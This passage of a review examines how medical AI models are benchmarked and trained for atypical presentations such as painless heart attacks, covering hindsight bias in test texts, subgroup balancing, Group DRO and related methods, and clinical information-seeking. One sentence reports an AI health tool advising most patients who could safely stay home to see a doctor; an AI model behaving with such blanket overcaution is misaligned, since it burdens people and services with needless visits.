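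### Texts written after the diagnosis

Most tests of medical language models use texts that someone wrote after learning the diagnosis. A doctor who knows that a patient had a heart attack is more likely to mention an aching jaw and to leave out that the patient ate seafood the night before. The text may be accurate and still make the diagnosis much easier than it was when the patient arrived.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much easier hindsight makes diagnosis. They prepared several descriptions of each of 1,053 patients from records of emergency admissions to an American hospital. Four open language models then used each description to choose the most likely of 50 groups of diagnoses.

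| What the models read | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint on arrival | 25.2% |
| Triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| Summary of the kind used in benchmarks | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Compared with the triage record, the benchmark summaries raised accuracy by 14 percentage points and the discharge histories raised it by 20. On another 1,091 patients, the gains were 11 and 18 points.

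Test builders usually try to keep descriptions from revealing the answer by removing texts that name the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues applied such a filter, and almost half of the summaries that passed still contained a diagnostic term. Deleting these terms from every description left the differences unchanged, so they weren't the main problem. Other words also revealed the answer, such as "melena" (black stools), which points to bleeding in the gut.

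Hindsight explains only part of the difference, because a doctor taking the history on arrival would also have learned things that the triage nurse didn't write down. The hospital's data have no notes from that conversation, so the 14 and 20 points are upper limits on the effect of hindsight. The inflated scores may matter less for choosing between models, since six interactive systems kept almost the same ranking whichever description they read.

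Some tests let a model order examinations and use a second language model, a simulator, to invent results for examinations the real patient never had. The simulator can make an atypical patient look typical. Zhu and colleagues did not study atypical patients separately, but they looked at laboratory results that were normal in a particular patient although most people with the disease have abnormal ones. One simulator, given the patient's later record and the diagnosis, replaced 61% of these normal results with the abnormal result typical of the disease. Given only the main complaint, it still replaced 39%.

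Even a case description from the day of arrival is written by a professional. People describing their own symptoms leave things out, use the wrong words and mention unrelated complaints. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemini with people who used the Fitbit app. Of the 13,917 participants who completed a conversation about their symptoms, 1,228 also reported a diagnosis from a health professional.

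The right diagnosis was among Gemini's first five for 91.5% of 50 short written cases designed for testing symptom checkers. It was there for 77.7% of the people who described their illness in a structured survey, and for 72.6% of those who talked to the app. (One passage of the paper swaps the last two figures, but its detailed tables agree with each other.)

The patients and diseases differed between these tests, so the drop of 19 points doesn't measure the effect of ordinary language alone. Some participants may also have misreported their diagnosis. But Breda and colleagues left out conversations that contained too little information for a plausible diagnosis, which probably raised the score. In another study they cite, which used the same written cases throughout, accuracy fell from about 95% when a language model was given the cases directly to 34.5% when members of the public passed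 on the information.

A fixed text also can't show whether a model asks good questions. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five styles of conversation with Gemini. The four styles in which Gemini gathered more information before its final answer were all more accurate than the one that let the user lead. A tester can check whether a model asks good questions by preparing facts that it receives only if it asks for them.

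### What standards ask about subgroups

Reporting rules mostly concern groups of people. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems to include accuracy for specific groups of people. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for medical prediction models, recommends giving results for key subgroups, such as sociodemographic groups. A developer could provide detailed tables by age, sex and ethnicity without counting the heart attacks that lacked chest pain.

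Kopka and Feufel observe that current evaluations of symptom checkers do not specifically include atypical presentations. They leave open whether written cases are suitable for testing how symptom checkers handle these presentations, partly because it is hard to agree on the right answer for an atypical patient. Agreement is hard when the only evidence is a short written case and a panel's opinion. It is easier when later tests have confirmed a heart attack, though doctors could still disagree about how urgent the case looked on the first day.

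Their procedure might make the gap worse. They want the cases to reflect what people enter into symptom checkers. This is sensible for estimating average accuracy, but a representative set of 45 cases could easily contain no atypical heart attack. They also advise evaluators to try the cases on a few symptom checkers and drop any case on which the better checkers do no better than the worse ones.

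A heart attack whose only symptom is nausea could easily fail that check. A crude symptom checker that sends nearly everyone to hospital would get it right, while a more accurate one that has learned what nausea usually means would get it wrong. Kopka and Feufel let evaluators keep a case that no checker solved if it is plausible and physicians can solve it, but they make no such exception for a case that only the worse checkers solved.

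## Which changes to data and training help?

A developer whose model misses painless heart attacks can change the data, the training method, or what happens when someone uses the model. Extra cases help if they contain information missing from the existing ones. Special training methods help most when a model relies on a shortcut or neglects a rare class. Neither helps much with a form of the disease unlike anything in the training data, so patients who have it depend mainly on further tests and on doctors.

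### When do more examples help?

Developers usually assume that a model will do better on a subgroup if more of the training data comes from that subgroup. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested this on models that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, classify skin lesions and flag toxic comments. They trained each model on a random sample, then trained it further on fixed-size sets in which a subgroup's share ranged from 0 to 100%.

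The X-ray model read older patients' X-rays equally well whatever share of its further training data came from older patients, from none to all. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its further training had included no images from that source. Most effects were modest, partly because the first round of training had already covered every subgroup. When the researchers retrained the whole network or started from scratch, the effects were up to ten times as large.

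Rare subgroups were not the ones that gained most, and neither were those on which the model had done badly. X-rays showing support devices made up less than 20% of the original training data, yet adding more of them did not help. A better guide was how differently the network represented two subgroups with the same label. Let ε be the *total variation distance* between their representations, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For two classifiers built on the same representation but trained on different mixes, Alloula and colleagues proved that

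change in a subgroup's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

where both changes are absolute values. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, a new mix can change the subgroup's accuracy by at most four percentage points. If ε is 0.5, the formula allows any change at all, so it can show that rebalancing is pointless but never that it will work.

In two large X-ray models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by camera view or type of procedure raised mean subgroup accuracy by two or three points.

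The same reasoning suggests that adding cases of painless heart attacks to the training data would help some models more than others, depending on their input. A network that reads electrocardiograms may represent painful and painless heart attacks almost identically, so the extra cases would add little. They should help more with a model that reads only symptoms, because it would represent the two kinds very differently.

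Alloula and colleagues warn that developers could use such results as an excuse not to collect data on neglected groups. Their subgroups were also coarse, so even if the balance between white and non-white patients makes no difference, a smaller ethnic group could still need more examples.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a hospital can afford to label 1,000 heart attacks for training, and 10% of its heart attack patients have atypical symptoms. *Representation Matters* (2021) gives a formula for dividing such a budget. It assumes that the error on each subgroup falls as a power p of the number of examples from it. If the subgroups are equally hard, the division that gives the lowest average error across all patients is

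training share of subgroup g = γ_g^(1/(p+1)) / Σ_h γ_h^(1/(p+1))

where γ_g is the subgroup's share of patients. With p = 1, the atypical share should be √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9) = 25%. The hospital should therefore label 250 atypical cases, more than the 100 it would get by random sampling but fewer than the 500 that would make the groups equal. Each extra atypical case teaches the model more because it has seen fewer of them, but the typical form affects more patients. Under the same assumptions, a hospital that wanted the lowest possible error on its worst-served group would choose equal shares.

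Pan and colleagues asked whether equal shares of each subgroup in the training data are best even when the test weights every subgroup equally. They studied tasks with four subgroups, such as water birds and land birds photographed against water or land. In their theory, they assumed that each picture has two normally distributed features, one that always fits the label and one that often does. This let them calculate the accuracy of the best simple classifier for any training mix. Equal shares gave an adjusted accuracy of 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes they tried gave 91.8% or more.

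Many unequal mixes are therefore about as good as equal ones, at least in theory. A developer who starts with very skewed data may also improve the model faster by not heading straight for equal shares. Pan and colleagues describe a mix by three numbers: the frequency of the positive class, and how often the second feature fits the label within each class. They calculate how adjusted accuracy changes with each number and move the mix in the direction of steepest improvement:

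new mix = old mix + step size × (gradient of adjusted accuracy / length of the gradient)

They compared this method with moving towards equal shares on four data sets (three of images and one of online comments), starting from three skewed mixes on each. After 15 steps, their method had the higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 percentage points and about 6.5 on average. But they had picked starting mixes where the theory predicted a clear advantage, so the gain in a typical project is likely to be smaller. The method needs subgroup labels, because it uses a model's accuracy on each group to estimate how easy each feature is to detect.

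Another experiment shows how making subgroups equal in size can do harm. It used 9,000 bird pictures in four subgroups of 6,404, 1,444, 1,124 and 28. Equalising them by copying pictures, or *oversampling*, meant that each of the 28 appeared about 229 times. Worst-group accuracy was then 36.6%, slightly below the 37.6% without balancing. With the unequal mix that Pan and colleagues' method recommended, each of the 28 appeared about 31 times and worst-group accuracy was 54.1%. A network can easily memorise 28 pictures, so showing them more often soon stops helping.

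The alternative is to discard pictures from the larger groups. Giving every group an equal share this way leaves only 112 pictures, while the recommended mix keeps 454 and reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.8%. The gain in worst-group accuracy over equal shares is unclear because the reported figures for equal shares can't both be right. The paper gives an average of 77.7% across groups and 83.7% for the worst group, but an average can't be lower than the minimum. If the two figures were swapped, the gain was about seven points.

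### Invented cases

Copying adds no new information, so developers may want to create synthetic cases instead. This works well for the bird pictures, which researchers make by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. Changing the background doesn't change the bird, so they can make as many pictures of water birds on land as they like.

Illnesses are harder to edit, because deleting "chest pain" from the record of a typical heart attack leaves a patient who is otherwise typical. Real patients without chest pain are older on average, more often have heart failure and reach hospital later. A model trained on the edited records could do well on other edited records and still miss heart attacks in real patients without chest pain.

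A language model could write complete cases, but it may leave out the features that make them atypical. In Zhu and colleagues' study of hindsight, when the simulator invented test results, it often made them too typical.

Synthetic data could also reproduce stereotypes. A generator that has learned the common claim about women's heart attack symptoms might describe mostly nausea and fatigue when asked for cases in women, although most women with heart attacks have chest pain. A model trained on these cases could learn a new shortcut, associating heart attacks with chest pain in men but not in women. It is unclear how often generators make this mistake, but a team can check for it by comparing the symptoms in its synthetic cases with those in a registry. The team should also keep synthetic cases out of the final test, since a model could score well by learning patterns specific to the generator.

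### Training for the worst subgroup

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss, where the *loss* measures how wrong its answers are. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, looks for the model whose largest subgroup loss is as small as possible:

ordinary training: minimise Σ_g α_g · L_g

Group DRO: minimise max_g L_g

Here L_g is the average loss on subgroup g and α_g is its share of the training data. Suppose that 90% of heart attacks in the data are typical, and training could produce either of two models:

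| | Typical loss | Atypical loss | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Ordinary training selects model A, while Group DRO selects model B, which performs twice as badly as model A on typical patients but three times as well on atypical ones.

The algorithm gives each subgroup a weight. After each training step, it multiplies the weight by e^(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If both groups start at 0.5 and η is 1, model A's losses change the weights to about 0.31 for typical cases and 0.69 for atypical ones, so the next training step concentrates on atypical patients.

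Group DRO has two weaknesses that follow from the formula. First, a large network can fit nearly all its training examples, and once every subgroup's training loss is close to zero, the weights have little effect. Second, the method assumes that training can reduce the largest loss. If a patient's record contains only the complaint of feeling sick, some of the loss on such patients will remain whatever the model does. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.10 on typical patients and 0.62 on atypical patients, and another has losses of 0.50 and 0.60. Group DRO would choose the second model, even though its loss is 0.40 higher on typical patients and only 0.02 lower on atypical ones.

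Group DRO also requires a subgroup label for every training case. *Just Train Twice* avoids this by using a first model's mistakes as a guide:

1. Train an ordinary model, stopping before it has memorised the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model on data in which those examples count several times.

The first model's mistakes will include many atypical patients, but also patients with wrong labels. If a doctor recorded a painless heart attack as gastritis and the model correctly predicts a heart attack, the method counts the prediction as a mistake and gives extra weight to the doctor's error.

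*Last-layer retraining* assumes that an ordinary network has already learned useful features but combines them badly:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Retrain that layer on held-out cases, giving each subgroup equal weight.

The third step minimises (1/G) Σ_g L_g plus a penalty on large weights in the last layer, where G is the number of subgroups. It needs subgroup labels only for the held-out cases, which takes much less work than labelling the whole training set.

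### What worked in tests

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 data sets. Later studies still use this benchmark, called Subpopulation Shift, as a baseline. The table gives some of its worst-group accuracies. The methods in the table had no subgroup labels, so Group DRO and last-layer retraining treated each class as a group.

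| Data | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 69.1% | 73.1% | 71.2% | 89.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour and gender) | 57.6% | 68.3% | 48.3% | 73.7% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 74.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 50.1% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 60.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 67.4% | 64.9% | 67.1% |
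| Living17 (unseen kinds of animal) | 27.7% | 31.1% | 28.3% | 26.3% |

The methods helped when the model had relied on a shortcut, as with the birds, or when one class was rare, as in CheXpert. They did little when both classes were common and only an attribute was rare, which is the main problem in MIMIC-CXR. Retraining the last layer on balanced data added 8.1 points on average for shortcuts, 11.9 for rare classes, and nothing for rare attributes. In the first two cases, the network had apparently already learned the right features, and retraining only had to change how they were weighted.

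No training method consistently helped with subgroups missing from the training data. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) introduced Living17 and other tests for this problem, which put some subtypes of a class in the training data and others in the test. Larger and more varied *pretraining* data, which a network learns from before it is trained on the task, raised worst-group accuracy on the image data sets. This is encouraging for atypical patients, because a new image is less likely to be completely unlike anything in the training data if the network has been trained on many kinds of image.

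Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. A model can detect more of a rare class simply by predicting it more often. This may explain part of the large gain on CheXpert, since the methods balanced the classes without information about the subgroups.

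A developer must also decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. On six data sets, choosing the version with the best overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15 points below the best available. Choosing the version with the best accuracy on its worse class reduced that gap to 1.8 points. This method needs no subgroup labels and is probably the cheapest improvement on the list for a hospital.

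Just Train Twice depends heavily on whether developers can tune it on labelled subgroups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists published results obtained with such tuning. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 83.8% on the birds and from 47.7% to 81.5% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about eight points on the birds and seven on CelebA.

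### Newer methods

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) replaces a network's last layer with 15 prototypes for each class. It trains each prototype on a different random sample and penalises similarity between them, so that they can fit different subgroups. The 15 then vote on each new case. This directly addresses the problem that an average heart attack may not resemble any real patient's.

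Without subgroup labels, the prototypes raised worst-group accuracy from 77.9% to 94.1% on the birds and from 66.5% to 84.6% on CelebA. They also raised accuracy from 53.3% to 63.0% on new kinds of animal in Living17, where the older methods had mostly failed. On abusive comments, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 68.9%.

On the CheXpert X-rays, the gain was only from 75.6% to 76.8%. Ordinary training did far better than the 41.7% in the earlier benchmark because To and colleagues trained for longer and varied the images more by cropping and flipping them. These simple changes apparently helped more than the prototypes did. Almost any new method can look good when compared with a weak version of ordinary training.

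Subgroup labels on the held-out data raised the prototype method's score further on some tasks, such as CelebA, where it rose from 84.6% to 90.3%. The labels made no difference on the bird task, and the CheXpert score was slightly lower with them (76.0%).

None of these X-ray results directly concerns atypical disease. The subgroups in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR combine the label with an attribute that both healthy and sick people can have. These tests do not cover subgroups that exist only among the sick, such as "collapsed lung without a chest drain".

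Two methods from 2026 are designed to find the subgroups automatically. One of them, ProME, by Wang and colleagues, splits the training cases in half by how much closer each case lies to its own class's prototype than to the other class's. It then trains the network to do equally well on both halves and retrains the last layer on labelled subgroups. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% across three data sets, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that used the same labels.

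The way ProME finds its subgroups may matter less than this suggests. In one controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues took the prototypes either from the network being trained or from a separate, fixed one. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with the first and 69.0% with the second, but after last-layer retraining the two were nearly equal, at 90.3% and 90.6%.

The other method, by Kim and colleagues, adapts models for data in tables, the form of most hospital records. One of these models, TabPFN, classifies a new row by giving more weight to some labelled rows than to others. In a simulation, when TabPFN classified a typical minority case, it gave only 23% of that weight to rows from the same group. Kim and colleagues clustered the training rows to estimate the groups and applied Group DRO to just 0.016% of the model's parameters, which raised the share to 56%. In terms of exemplar theory,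 the model now compared unusual cases more with other cases like them.

On five data sets, the method raised average worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 72.6% and mean accuracy across groups from 73.8% to 79.3%. These tasks concerned income, bank customers, shoppers and taxi journeys, not patients. In at least one case, predicting incomes in Massachusetts, the method lowered worst-group accuracy, from 77.0% to 70.9%.

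### When the minority itself changes

All these methods can fail if the atypical patients at a new hospital differ from those in the training data. Suppose the painless heart attacks in the training data are mostly in people with diabetes, while those at the new hospital are mostly in very old people. Both sets of patients belong to the labelled subgroup "no chest pain". Group DRO protects against a change in how common that subgroup is, but not against a change in what its patients are like.

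Jo and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men made up only about 1% of the data. Of the blond men, they kept only those without glasses in the training set and only those with glasses in the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8%, and another method's fell from 91.0% to 56.3%.

Their own method prepares for such changes during training. It takes the network's internal representation of each case and shifts it a small distance in the direction that increases the loss most. It then trains on the shifted version, still giving more weight to the subgroup with the largest loss:

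minimise max_β Σ_g β_g · (average over subgroup g of the worst loss within distance ε_g)

The β's are subgroup weights that add up to 1. The allowed distance is ε_g = ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training cases in the subgroup. With 10,000 typical cases and 100 atypical ones, the atypical cases can move ten times as far. This makes sense because a small sample is a poorer guide to the rest of its subgroup. The paper's title calls the set of possible test populations a *hierarchical ambiguity set* because both the mix of subgroups and the members of each subgroup can change.

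The method scored 72.1% on blond men with glasses, 12 points higher than Group DRO, but its average accuracy was about one point lower. The gain was smaller, from 91.7% to 93.7%, when the unusual water birds were ducks and similar birds in training but seabirds in the test.

It still lost 18 points when the men put on glasses. The method prepares a model for cases close to those in its training data, but a truly different form of a disease may be much further from that data. The method also needs subgroup labels in training, so it can't protect a subgroup nobody has recognised.

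### Asking, declining and referring

A model can also do better on atypical patients by getting more information before it answers. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 32 language models would do this, using 20 difficult blood cancer cases written for the study. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to the choice of long-term treatment. In each round, a model could request one piece of information at a time before giving its diagnosis and plan.

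The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. But in the last round, where genetic results mattered most, the models obtained only 26% of what was available, compared with 57% in the earlier rounds. Several asked for one or two items and then answered.

The correlation doesn't prove that asking more questions would make a given model more accurate, because stronger models may both ask more questions and have more knowledge. Newer models also scored higher, and companies have since released stronger ones. Still, a model can't use a genetic result it didn't request.

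The test scored the models' answers, not the burden of the examinations they ordered. That burden matters in a hospital, since testing troponin in every older patient with nausea or breathlessness would produce hundreds of false alarms while finding a few heart attacks. Asking about sweating or jaw pain takes only a minute, though a patient who says yes will often need an ECG.

Another option is to refer a patient to a doctor when the model's confidence is low. Suppose 10,000 people come to a hospital with symptoms that could come from the heart, and 1,000 of them are having heart attacks. The model detects 905 and would send the other 95 home. The hospital requires doctors to see the 1,500 people whom the model would send home with the least confidence, and this group includes 60 of the 95.

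If the doctors recognise half of the 60, overall sensitivity rises from 90.5% to 93.5%, with 50 consultations for each extra heart attack found. If the hospital instead gives all 1,500 a blood test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, it finds 54 of the 60 and overall sensitivity rises to 95.9%, but the test also produces 144 false alarms. Referral therefore works much better when it leads to a measurement rather than another person's first impression, because doctors and models may well miss the same patients.

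The benefit also depends on how many missed patients have low-confidence predictions. If only 20 of the 95 missed patients were among the 1,500, the doctors would find ten of them, and sensitivity would rise by one point for the same amount of work. Low confidence is an unreliable signal for atypical patients, and recalibrating it by atypicality won't help with a heart attack that looks just like gastritis.

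A model can also decline to answer without passing the case to anyone. This prevents a wrong answer, but a person at home with a painless heart attack is no safer for it. Advising everyone to see a doctor would cause unnecessary visits, and ChatGPT Health already gave that advice to most patients who could safely have stayed at home. Models may also rarely decline, even when given the option, as the anatomy test showed.

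### Do medicine's remedies work for models?

According to exemplar theory, doctors will recognise more atypical patients if they have seen a wider range of cases. This remedy often works in models. Further training on photographs of dark skin closed the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin, and removing unusual pictures from training mainly reduced a network's accuracy on similar ones. A model can also train on far more cases than any student can study. But the X-ray results for older patients show that extra examples sometimes don't help, and a model needs cases that resemble the ones it misses.

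Contrasting cases help students learn which features separate two diseases that look alike. The closest equivalent for a model is a pair of cases that differ in one decisive detail. This has been tested for lesions in images, where Gurram's small model did better than the leading models after training on images with erased lesions. Pairing painless heart attacks with gastritis is a plausible use of the same method, but it is untested.

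Developers have little reason to copy mixed practice, in which students study cases of different diseases together. Developers normally shuffle the training data, which already mixes the diseases, and models still fail on atypical cases. Mixed practice is also meant to get students to compare neighbouring examples, whereas a standard classifier only adjusts its weights to reduce the error on each batch. Even in students, the evidence that it works is inconsistent.

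Medicine's most successful remedy was to rely less on recognition and more on tests such as troponin. The equivalent for a model is to give it the test result even when the patient's story doesn't suggest a heart attack. This would plausibly help, since the model would no longer have to rely on nausea alone, but the benefit for atypical patients is untested. The blood cancer cases suggest that a hospital shouldn't leave the choice of tests entirely to the model, which may stop requesting them too early. A fixed rule, such as an ECG for every breathless patient over a certain age, would supply the evidence even when the model rated a heart problem as very unlikely.
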